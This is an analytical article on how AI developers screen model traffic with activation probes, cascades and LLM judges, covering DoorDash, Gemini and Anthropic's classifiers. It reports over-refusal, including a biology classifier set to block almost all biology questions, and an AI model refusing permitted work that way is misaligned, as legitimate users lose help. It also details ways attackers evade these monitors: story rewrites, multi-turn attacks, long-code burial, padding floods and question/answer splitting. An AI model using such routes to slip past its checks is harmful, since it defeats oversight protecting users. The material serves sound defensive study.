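Training a probe is harder than running it, because each label covers a whole conversation but the probe has to judge the conversation while the model is still writing. Suppose two conversations both begin by explaining how a heater's tilt switch works, and only one goes on to explain how to disable it. The shared opening is harmless, but it is labelled harmful in one conversation and harmless in the other. Ordinary training would push the probe towards estimating a 50% chance of harm for that opening.

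Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful. They first average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token can't set off an alarm. If z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the error at token t counts with the weight

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

With their setting of τ = 1, a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The harmless opening of a harmful conversation therefore has almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation has a large effect, which is useful because one alarm is enough to stop an answer. In their tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that got past the probe, and using both reduced it most.

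### What probes cost on a real server

Counting operations leaves out the work of moving data around a server. The Alibaba team measured the full overhead of its probes by running three of the company's Qwen models, with 9 to 122 billion parameters, with and without them. Prompts had 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, and answers had 512.

| Version of PGuard | Largest loss of output per second | Largest extra delay before the first token |
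|---|---|---|
| Judges each token alone | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Keeps running averages of earlier tokens | 2.3% | 3.6% |
| Keeps a trained memory of earlier tokens | 2.9% | 1.4% |

Before the team optimised the software, output fell by between 2.4% and 5.3%. Much of the delay came from launching many tiny calculations and from the processor and graphics chip waiting for each other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the overhead as effectively zero, which is accurate for the arithmetic but slightly too low for a working service.

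A few percent is still far less than a second model would add. If the largest measured delays applied to the shop, they would add about 0.1 seconds to its three-second answer. A separate harmful-advice check takes 0.6 seconds and can't finish until the draft is complete. The probe finishes scoring the question before the model starts to write, then scores the answer as the model writes it.

*PGuard* also shows how checks can share computation while producing separate results. A trained gate combines the activations from selected layers, and nine small classifiers read the result. Together they cover 29 categories of risk, and the developer can set a separate threshold and response for each. The engineers combined the classifiers' 18 matrix multiplications into two, arranging the numbers in blocks so that each classifier still produces its own result. Because all nine classifiers share the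 gate, none of them can use a signal that it discards, even if that signal would have been useful.

With the 9-billion-parameter model, the best versions had an average F1 of 0.836 on questions, about the same as the best separate guard model at 0.834. On answers, the best version scored 0.860 and the best separate guard model scored 0.881. Judging each token without memory of earlier ones lowered the score on answers to 0.795, so the memory is worth its small overhead.

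False alarms are a weakness of this approach. PGuard's versions flagged 6% to 16% of harmless questions that look dangerous, compared with 4% to 10% for the separate guard models. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. A shop that sells tools or chemicals receives many such questions, so it should test for false alarms before replacing its separate checks.

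The probes often flag unsafe answers early. Of the unsafe answers that PGuard detected, it flagged 86% within the first tenth of the text. But many answers in safety tests are dangerous from the first sentence, because the model has agreed to a dangerous request. The tip about the tape could come at the end of an otherwise good answer, and no check can flag it before the model has written it.

### Tied to one answering model

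Only someone who can read the answering model's activations can build a probe. If the heater shop rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic, only the provider can add one. To build its own probe, the shop would have to run a model with downloadable weights on servers it controls.

The probe also works only with the model it was trained on, because other models have different layers and activation patterns. The Alibaba team chose the layers and trained the probes again for each model, and the results didn't improve steadily with model size. On questions about cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, the simplest version scored 0.83 with the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.77 with the 122-billion-parameter one. A service that relied on probes would have to retrain every check if it made a switch like GOV.UK Chat's from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's, whereas a separate guard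 model would at most need new tests.

Sharing the answering model's activations probably helps more against jailbreaks than against honest mistakes. To answer a disguised request, the model has to work out what it means, so its activations are likely to contain that meaning even if the words look innocent. But if the model recommends an extension lead for a heater because it has never learned that heaters can overheat one, its activations may contain no sign of danger. A separate judge whose policy mentions extension leads can still catch that answer.

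## Screening everything cheaply and escalating the doubtful cases

A probe or small guard model can score every message for very little money. A large judge is often more accurate, but too expensive to run on everything. A cascade runs the cheap check on every message and sends only those with inconclusive scores to the judge. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, in which a simple test quickly rejected most candidates.

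### How a cascade works

The first check gives each message x a score s(x), which is higher the more the message looks like a violation. A one-threshold cascade then works as follows:

1. If the score is at or below the threshold, the software lets the message through.
2. If the score is above it, the judge reads the message and decides.

A two-threshold cascade also blocks the messages with the highest scores at once, so the judge reads only those in the middle:

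$$\text{verdict}(x)=\begin{cases}\text{pass} & \text{if } s(x)\le\tau_1\\ \text{judge decides} & \text{if } \tau_1<s(x)<\tau_2\\ \text{block} & \text{if } s(x)\ge\tau_2\end{cases}$$

If the first check costs c₁ per message, the judge costs c₂, and a share *e* of messages goes to the judge, the expected cost per message is

$$c_1 + e\,c_2$$

This is less than the cost of running the judge on everything as long as *e* is below 1 − c₁/c₂, a condition that *CT0* (2026) derives for a cybersecurity model. If the judge costs 100 times as much as the first check and runs on 10% of messages, the cascade costs 11% as much as the judge alone. A free first check would only lower that to 10%, so the cost depends mostly on the share of messages escalated. *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026) gives a rule for when the second stage costs more in total than the first. If 5% of messages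 are escalated, it does so once a second-stage call costs more than 20 first-stage calls.

A cascade shortens the average wait more than it shortens the longest waits. Suppose the first check takes 0.1 seconds, the judge takes 2 seconds, and 10% of messages go to the judge. The average delay is 0.3 seconds, but the p95 latency is 2.1 seconds because more than 5% of messages wait for the judge. If the shop escalated only 4% of messages, its p95 latency would drop to 0.1 seconds.

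### Why misses add up

A one-threshold cascade has two checks for the same danger, but neither backs up the other. The software blocks a violation only if the first check flags it and the judge then confirms it. If the first check misses 2% of violations and the judge misses 5% of those it receives, the share that gets through is

$$0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 0.069$$

or 6.9%, which is worse than either check alone. If both checks read everything and either could block, only 0.1% would get through, assuming independent errors. Shared errors, which weaken a backup, slightly help a cascade. If the first check missed only violations that the judge would also miss, the total would fall to 5%, but it could never go lower.

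False alarms fall instead, because a harmless message now has to fool both checks. Suppose the heater shop's first check flags 9.1% of harmless questions and its judge flags 2%. In the two-threshold version, the first check gives top scores to 68% of jailbreak attempts and 0.1% of harmless questions, and the software blocks those at once. Another 30% of attempts and 9% of harmless questions go to the judge. With independent errors, the shop's 508 attempts and 26,000 harmless questions would produce these totals:

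| Arrangement | Attempts let through | Harmless questions blocked | Calls to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 10 | 2,366 | 0 |
| Judge alone | 25 | 520 | 26,508 |
| Both read everything, either can block | 1 | 2,839 | 26,508 |
| One-threshold cascade | 35 | 47 | 2,864 |
| Two-threshold cascade | 18 | 73 | 2,492 |

The two-threshold cascade lets through fewer attempts than the judge alone, because the first check blocks some that the judge would have passed. However, the 26 harmless questions with top scores get no review.

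The false-alarm figures for both cascades are too low, because questions that confuse the first check are often hard for the judge too. The judge can then repeat the first check's mistakes instead of correcting them, which limits how much cascades can gain with judges as similar as those Rao and Callison-Burch tested.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running company departments, uses a one-threshold cascade in its Guardian product. *ServiceNow Now Assist Guardian*, a post by company employee MdKamranA, describes a fast classifier that scans everything and a 120-billion-parameter judge model that checks only what the classifier flags. The judge therefore can't catch anything the classifier missed. It also receives the classifier's assessment, with instructions to overrule it only on clear, compelling evidence. This makes the judge less likely to release a real attack, but also less likely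 to correct a false alarm.

### Which cases to escalate

A cascade works best if the first check's mistakes cluster near the middle of its scale. In a test reported in *CT0*, a fast classifier was right in 94.8% of cases. When the 15% of cases with scores between 0.3 and 0.7 were escalated, the classifier was right on 99.6% of the rest. The escalated cases therefore contained about 93% of its errors.

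Scores aren't always this informative. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) tested a cascade that checks whether source documents support a claim. The decision model Jev answered when it was confident, and a larger model, Astra, handled the rest:

| | Cascade | Astra alone |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 74.10% | 73.83% |
| Cost per thousand claims | $2.92 | $8.93 |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 19.22% | 14.14% |

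The cascade matched Astra's accuracy at a third of the cost, but escalating the same share of claims at random was about as accurate and cost $2.81. The cascade also accepted more unsupported claims, which are equivalent to misses. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but a developer who tunes a cascade for accuracy should still check its miss rate separately.

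Merging affects how many cases go to the judge. *RubricSearch* (Dai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a cascade to grade a search agent's answers during training. Jev scored each answer on several criteria, and if any score fell between 0.3 and 0.7, a language model judged all the criteria again in one merged call. This cut the estimated cost of judging from $22.56 to $2.27 per training run, and the trained agent scored about the same (68.12% with the cascade and 67.95% with the language model alone).

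If doubt about any one safety rule sends a message to the judge, each added rule sends more messages there. For example, if a first check is unsure about each of ten rules 5% of the time, independently, about 40% of messages go to the judge. A developer could instead ask the judge only about the doubtful rules, which keeps its prompt short and its verdicts separate.

### DoorDash's chat messages

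The delivery company DoorDash uses a cascade called SafeChat to screen messages between customers and couriers for abuse. Users exchange over 4 million chat messages a day, and a large language model call took 2 to 10 seconds on average. DoorDash didn't send every message to an LLM because that was too slow for a live chat and too expensive at that volume, according to Pereira's *SafeChat*, a conference talk that InfoQ published in August 2026.

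DoorDash therefore trained a small classifier that returns a score within 100 milliseconds for 90% of messages. The classifier sends messages that score above 0.5 for "unsafe" to the LLM, which is fewer than 10% of them.

The LLM call is itself a merged check that scores the message for several kinds of abuse, such as threats, profanity and sexual content. Depending on the severity, the software censors a swear word, blocks an insult or, in the worst cases, cancels the order. Pereira recommends scores over yes-or-no verdicts because developers can later adjust a threshold or add a category. DoorDash added a category for disrespect after finding that most complaints were about it.

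*SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), a post on DoorDash's engineering blog, describes an earlier rule that used an LLM to score messages from 0 to 5 in three categories. The courier could cancel the delivery if a customer's message scored 4 or higher in at least two. With a halo effect, extreme profanity could also raise the LLM's score for threats, so a message with only one serious problem could allow the courier to cancel.

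Separate calls would reduce this risk, and a cascade makes them more affordable. If 10% of messages reach the second stage and each gets three separate calls, the average is 0.3 LLM calls per message, far fewer than one merged call for every message.

The first version of SafeChat had three stages. A free moderation service with an "extremely low" threshold cleared about 90% of messages, a fast LLM cleared most of the rest, and a more precise LLM scored the remaining 0.2%. After several months, DoorDash had about 10 million data points to train its own classifier. A team without labelled examples can also start by using general models to collect them.

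It is unclear how many messages now reach the LLM. According to the blog post, the classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone, which would leave about 8,000 LLM calls a day, while the talk's limit of 10% would allow up to 400,000. Pereira also says that a small single-digit percentage of messages are unsafe, which means at least 40,000 a day. If only 8,000 messages reached the LLM, most of the unsafe ones would not be among them, so the figures probably come from different periods or use different definitions of "unsafe".

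DoorDash reports that incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly 50% after it introduced SafeChat, though other changes over the same period may have contributed. DoorDash (2024) said more than 99.99% of deliveries had no safety incident, so a 50% drop would prevent fewer than 50 incidents per million deliveries. The 50% figure also covers the whole system, including the power to cancel orders, so it doesn't measure how many more incidents an LLM checking every message would have prevented.

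### Violations the first check doesn't recognise

DoorDash's classifier let through abuse written in abbreviations. It scored the messages as safe, so they never reached the LLM, which might have understood the abbreviations. Pereira says the team usually learns of such gaps when a complaint reaches a safety worker. The team then collects examples and retrains the classifier, which is now in its ninth version.

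A small random sample could reveal some of these gaps earlier. If DoorDash sent 1% of cleared messages to the LLM after delivery, it would add about 36,000 calls a day to the existing 400,000, raising the bill by 9%. DoorDash could also use the sample to estimate the classifier's miss rate, at least for abuse the LLM can recognise.

Kisielewicz and colleagues measured the same problem with attacks on websites. They trained classifiers on six families of attack, then tested them on a seventh, hidden in real browsing traffic. They let each classifier escalate 5% of harmless requests. Path traversal attacks try to reach files a website doesn't mean to share. One classifier, ModernBERT, escalated 99.8% of these attacks when its training had included them. Without them in training, it escalated 55% on average, ranging from 50% to 81% over ten training runs.

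Widening the band of doubtful cases wouldn't have fixed this, because in those ten runs ModernBERT gave 37% to 60% of the unfamiliar attacks less than a 5% chance of being an attack. A first check can be confidently wrong about something new, so its confidence doesn't show whether a case should be escalated.

The researchers hadn't trained Jev on any of these attacks, although its undisclosed training data may have included similar ones. It escalated 99% of the traversal attacks. When ModernBERT, a cheaper check, screened the traffic first and passed only the most suspicious 20% to Jev, the two stages together escalated 79% of the unfamiliar traversal attacks. With a simpler classifier in place of ModernBERT, they escalated 19%.

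A traditional set of pattern rules did much better as the first stage, with 97%. But on 423 recently published exploits, running the rules before Jev escalated only 73%, compared with 98% for Jev alone. The rules gave most login-bypass attacks a score of zero because the requests look like ordinary use. The heater shop has a similar problem, because pattern rules would probably never send the tip about the extension lead to the judge.

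An attacker can also overload the second stage. Adding about 3,000 characters of meaningless parameters made Clef, another decision model, escalate 97% of harmless requests. If the second stage can handle ten requests per second, about ten padded requests per second would fill it, compared with about 200 ordinary ones. If the software lets messages through when the second stage times out, an attacker could send a flood of harmless messages to get a harmful one through.

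One defence is to make it harder for the first stage to clear a case. *HydroJEV* (2026), a study of attacks and faults in water networks, tested a cascade that accepts Jev's verdict that a case is harmless only if a second cheap screen agrees. All other cases go to a language model, including those where the call to Jev fails. If the shop had two such screens that each missed 2% of attempts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, about 1% of attempts would get past both. The one-threshold cascade would then let through 6.0% of attempts instead of 6.9%. Most of the remaining misses would come from the judge, so a more accurate judge would help more than a third screen.

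### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, as it processes a request. They compared the probes with the same model used as a judge, which costs more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe.

The researchers used nine test sets that differed in kind from the data they used to choose thresholds. Four contained harmless requests, including security questions that resemble attacks. The other five contained attacks. Some were spread over several turns of a conversation, some were surrounded by huge amounts of computer code, and in one set Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten the attacks as stories.

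| Test set | Type of error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | False alarms | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | False alarms | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarms | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarms | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks | Misses | 3.0% | 6.1% |
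| Attacks over several turns | Misses | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | Misses | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Misses | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The researchers combined these rates into a weighted average to compare the methods with one number. They gave false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security requests a weight of 2. Ordinary traffic got the most weight because attacks are rare. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for the judge.

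Those totals don't quite match the stated weights. Applying weights of 50, 5 and 2 to the rates in the table gives about 4.2% for the probe and 3.1% for the judge. The published totals fit a weight of 2 for misses. The judge's total is lower either way, but the gap grows from 0.6 points to 1.1 if misses get the weight the researchers intended.

The researchers then combined the probe and the judge in a two-threshold cascade. They chose the thresholds from labelled examples, starting with the judge reading everything. They then reassigned examples to the probe, which cleared those with the lowest scores and blocked those with the highest. At each step, they took examples from whichever end of the scale added the least error for each judge call saved. In some cases the error fell, because the probe was right and the judge was wrong.

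The best cascade sent about 8% of requests to the judge and had a lower weighted error than the probe or the judge alone. The choice of requests mattered, since sending a random 8% to the judge would have reduced the probe's error only from 2.64% to about 2.59%. Because the probe costs almost nothing, this cascade costs about a twelfth as much as running the judge on everything. A cascade was also reported to beat the judge at about a fiftieth of its cost, which means escalating only about 2% of requests.

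These results are less certain than they look. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for most of the arrangements, so the cascade's lead over the judge could be due to chance. The researchers chose the best thresholds by comparing results on the test data, which tends to make the best result look better than it is. They also report in an appendix that the best cascade escalates about 3% of cases, which would lower its cost by more than half.

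### Long and hostile requests

Several simpler probes failed on very long requests. One averaged its scores over the whole text and missed 99% of the attacks buried in long code, because a few suspicious tokens hardly change the average of a million. Another based its result on the highest-scoring tokens anywhere in the text. It missed none of these attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long requests, because a few of so many tokens will score high by chance.

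The selected probe avoids both problems by averaging over ten tokens at a time and using the highest of those averages. It handled long requests well even though its training data contained only short ones. Training another design on long requests also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive.

Attacks rewritten to avoid detection remained a problem. The selected probe missed 42.5% of those rewritten as stories, and even the judge missed about a fifth. A cascade would help with attacks that get an uncertain score from the probe, but not with those that the probe scores as clearly harmless. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

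They also advise against switching at random between two pairs of thresholds. Doing so lets a developer meet any budget, but an attacker could repeat a request until it happened to receive the more lenient pair. The cascade with the lowest error doesn't need randomness.

The research informed Google's use of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues don't say whether those versions also use the cascade.

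### Similar designs at Anthropic and OpenAI

Other laboratories have reported similar designs. Also in January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described a cascade at Anthropic in which a probe screens every exchange, with less than a fortieth of the computing overhead of the company's exchange classifier.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes classifiers that read the activations of two of its models, Sol and Terra, and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to the security company NeuralTrust, a warning pauses the answer until a separate check either blocks it or lets it continue. That would be a one-threshold cascade within a single answer. Most users would see no delay, and a false alarm would cause a pause instead of a refusal.

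NeuralTrust describes a second cascade, in which a fast classifier looks for conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a model that reasons about safety. The classifier only has to recognise the topic, which is easier than recognising harm, but it also sends many harmless conversations about those topics to the expensive model.

OpenAI reports that Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of its earlier models. It acknowledges that they also hinder harmless users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

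## Anthropic's classifiers for questions and answers: merged, then made cheap

Anthropic merged its classifiers in the first of several redesigns, the last of which produced its cascade. In 2025 the company used one classifier for questions and another for answers. It then replaced both with a single exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. Attackers found fewer serious weaknesses in the merged classifier than in the pair, so this case is useful for judging whether merging has to weaken protection.

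### The separate classifiers of 2025

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the original pair of classifiers, which were meant to stop people from using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and block. For instance, it allowed explaining school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. The researchers then had a language model generate training examples from the constitution.

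The first classifier read the question. The second read only the answer and updated its score with each new token, so it could stop a dangerous answer partway through. The researchers intended the two to back each other up. Because the answer classifier couldn't assess answers that make no sense without the question, they trained the question classifier to block requests for such answers.

In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points.

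The paper's best-known result came from an earlier prototype. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten dangerous questions and offered prizes of up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody found a jailbreak that produced answers to all ten in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused far more requests than the later version did. The paper therefore doesn't show that a single system both passed the long human test and had the low costs.

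### What a joint reading can detect

Further testing at Anthropic revealed attacks that exploited the separation between the question and answer classifiers. In these attacks, the model's answer looked harmless by itself and was dangerous only in the context of the question.

A small example shows why better training can't fully solve this. Suppose two customers ask the heater shop's chatbot about the tilt switch, and it replies with one word:

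| Question | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| "Can I tape the tilt switch down?" | Dangerous | Safe |
| "Should I leave the tilt switch alone?" | Safe | Dangerous |

A question check can only block a whole row of this table, and an answer check can only block a whole column. Every row and column contains a safe answer, so the shop can't block the dangerous answers without also blocking safe ones.

Adding the two checks' scores doesn't help either. Let f be the score for a question and g the score for an answer. Both dangerous cells would need a total above the threshold, and both safe cells a total at or below it. But the two dangerous cells together contain each question and each answer once, and so do the two safe cells:

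$$\underbrace{f(q_1)+g(\text{yes})+f(q_2)+g(\text{no})}_{\text{dangerous cells}} = \underbrace{f(q_1)+g(\text{no})+f(q_2)+g(\text{yes})}_{\text{safe cells}}$$

The left side would have to be more than twice the threshold and the right side at most twice the threshold, which is impossible because they are equal. A classifier that reads the question and answer together doesn't have this limit.

The separate classifiers could still stop most attacks because most real answers are longer than one word, and dangerous instructions usually look dangerous even without the question.

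The exchange classifier also keeps some of the backup that two checks provide, because an attack has to get past it several times as the answer grows. But the same model makes every check, so they all share its weaknesses. Cunningham and colleagues note that running an answer classifier alongside it could add protection, but they chose the simpler design and didn't test the combination.

### Four systems under attack

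Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the separate question and answer classifiers and compared it with three newer systems. They paid outsiders to attack each system with eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it produced answers to at least six of the eight questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Real requests refused |
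|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The merged check had less than half the vulnerability rate and about half the refusal rate of the two separate checks, but it cost 50% more.

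Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals for the final system, comparing its 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt pair in the table, the drop is only about a third, and the final system refused slightly more than the two before it. The refusal rates also come from different periods and answering models, so the small differences between the last three systems mean little.

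### How strong the evidence is

The vulnerability rates rest on very few cases. Suppose the separate pair and the exchange classifier were equally hard to break. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of their combined 921,000 attempts, so each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of turning up there. The chance of finding two or fewer there would be

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}\,0.245^{k}\,0.755^{\,15-k}\approx 0.25$$

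If the merged check and the pair were equally hard to break, a difference at least this large in the merged check's favour would occur by chance about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the merged check could be anywhere from twenty times as hard to break as the pair to about half as hard.

The final system's lead is even more fragile, because if attackers had found one more vulnerability, its rate would have been 0.0101 per thousand, the highest of the three newer systems.

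The three newer systems all read the question and answer together, and pooling them gives a somewhat clearer result. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate pair. By the same method, chance would produce a gap this large about 4.5% of the time. But this comparison groups the systems after the results were known, and two of them also had newer classifiers.

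These calculations are also too generous because they treat every attempt as independent. Attackers made the 198,000 attempts on the final system in about 1,736 hours, or nearly two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea.

Attackers also took longer to break the exchange classifier than the separate pair, which is another reason to merge. They found four jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions against the separate pair, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. They found only one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

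A bigger sample wouldn't show how much of the improvement came from letting the classifier see the questions and answers together, because the merger also changed the size of the model reading the answers. The original question classifier was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, and the answer classifier was a smaller model. The exchange classifier used Haiku 3.5 for both jobs, so some of the improvement may have come from the larger model. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to test an answer-only classifier of the same size as the exchange classifier, and the paper reports no such test.

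The systems also protected different models, with the separate pair guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because the 2025 work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

The researchers also changed the test for the two cascades. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave attackers sample questions with marking schemes. Better-prepared attackers would make the newer systems look weaker. Attackers also no longer had to use up credits, which may have encouraged more casual attempts and made the newer systems look stronger. Either effect could be larger than the differences between the last three rows.

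The results therefore don't suggest that merging weakened protection, but they can't show how much it helped. The tilt-switch example is a stronger reason to expect a benefit, but it applies only when merging gives the check more information. Putting the shop's personal-data and harmful-advice rules in one prompt gives the judge no new evidence about whether either rule was broken.

### Where the savings came from

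The merged calls priced earlier removed repeated processing, but this merger did not, because one classifier had processed the question and the other the answer. The cost rose because a larger model now processed the answers.

Anthropic then reduced the computing needed in two steps. The first, the cascade of two exchange classifiers, cut it by a factor of 5.4. More than half of that reduction came from engineering. A newer version of the larger classifier with a more efficient setup needed a third as much computing even without a cascade, so the cascade itself contributed a factor of about 1.8.

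The second step replaced the cascade's first classifier with a probe. The published figures show why this saved so much. The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and read everything, while about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If reading everything with the second classifier costs 1, the two cascades cost

$$\text{two classifiers: } \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \approx 0.43 \qquad\qquad \text{with a probe: } 0 + 0.055 = 0.055$$

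The first classifier accounted for 77% of the cascade's cost. The probe eliminated almost all of that cost, and only 5.5% of traffic went to the second stage. Together, these changes cut the cascade's cost by a factor of 7.9, which matches the roughly eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

If the separate classifiers add 23.7% to the cost of answering, as they did in 2025, the four systems would add about 24%, 36%, 7% and 0.8%. Anthropic estimates that the last one adds about 1% on traffic to Claude Opus 4.

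Most of these savings didn't depend on the merger, since Anthropic could also have put first stages that use little compute in front of its separate classifiers. However, a probe on the answer can hardly avoid using information from both the question and the answer, because the answering model has already processed the question when it writes each word, and its activations can reflect both.

### Two scores for one decision

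In the final system, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes the answer. If the score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The software then combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Unlike in the cascades described earlier, where the second check alone makes the decision, the probe's score here still carries slightly more than half the weight in the final score. Suppose the software blocks anything with a final score above 0. If the probe gives an exchange a score of 2 and the classifier gives it −1, the final score is 0.65 and the software blocks it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.8 and the software lets the exchange through.

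This average combines two estimates of the same danger, so a good result on one rule can't offset a violation of another, as it can in eBay's compliance score.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where it scored requests without acting on them. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the second stage cleared about 99% of that, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. If the probe had blocked everything it escalated, it would have refused about one request in 18.

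The researchers tested the benefit of averaging on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. They compared the probe with two external classifiers, one based on Haiku 4.5 and one about a third of its size. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks, doing better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the larger one.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked best, and clearly better than either alone. Combining the two external classifiers cost more but helped only a little. The researchers adjusted every arrangement to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. So the gain didn't come from blocking more harmless requests, as it can when a developer adds a second check.

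This is probably because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two checks order the same items from least to most suspicious. The correlation between the probe and the larger classifier was lower than the one between the two external classifiers.

This is notable because the researchers had trained the probe on part of the same data as the external classifiers, with labels from another of Anthropic's classifiers. The probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, the model being protected, while the external classifiers read the text, and that difference seems to have been enough to make its scores less similar to theirs.

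The researchers chose the weights on the same attacks they used for the test, which slightly overstates how well the combinations perform, although equal weights did almost as well for the probe and classifier. The rank correlation is also limited evidence of protection, because it covers the whole range of scores and protection depends on the few attacks that both checks score as harmless.

Anthropic merged the reading of questions and answers into one check, then brought back a second, different check only for exchanges the first escalates as suspicious, as in any cascade. The separate classifiers of 2025 both checked every exchange with a completed answer, one reading the question and the other the answer.

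### What Anthropic has reported since

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 says the company has repeatedly changed the classifiers, both to strengthen them and to reduce costs, so later results may concern different designs. Before a significant change, Anthropic generally pays outsiders to attack the new system. This is a good practice for any developer who merges checks to save money, because it tests the new system before users depend on it.

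A universal jailbreak is one that works on most dangerous questions in a field. Anthropic said in the same report that it knew of none that had been publicly available since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. It had learned of some privately, and fixing them took longer than it had hoped.

Later tests suggest that testing with human attackers makes classifiers look more robust than they are. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* that it had built an automated attacker and tried it on three generations of its biology classifiers, with eight questions for each. In 24 comparisons with the best human submission, the automated attacker won 23 and tied one. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the human contests had lasted weeks to months.

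By January, nobody in the prize programme had found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme had, with considerable effort and automated tools. A rate such as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts therefore measures how well a system resists a particular group of people, and can't predict how well it would resist software that searches for weaknesses continuously.

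The low refusal rates don't carry over to every use either. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately set the biology classifier to block almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company later rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, which cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. The scope of a rule can evidently affect false alarms far more than the choice between one classifier and two. Anthropic also made false alarms less disruptive by sending blocked requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 5, instead of refusing them.

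According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging on contractors' traffic. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the affected conversations, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate tests. Staff read those 62 conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse.

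A fault in the 2025 test had a similar effect on a smaller scale. One attacker seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the answer classifier had correctly flagged the text, and the software around it was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

Anthropic has also added a check that merges far more than the exchange classifier does. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. In one short reply, Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This costs little because the model reuses its stored computation for the conversation and writes only a few tokens.

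On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count misuse that both missed. Since June 2026, the method has also found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not.

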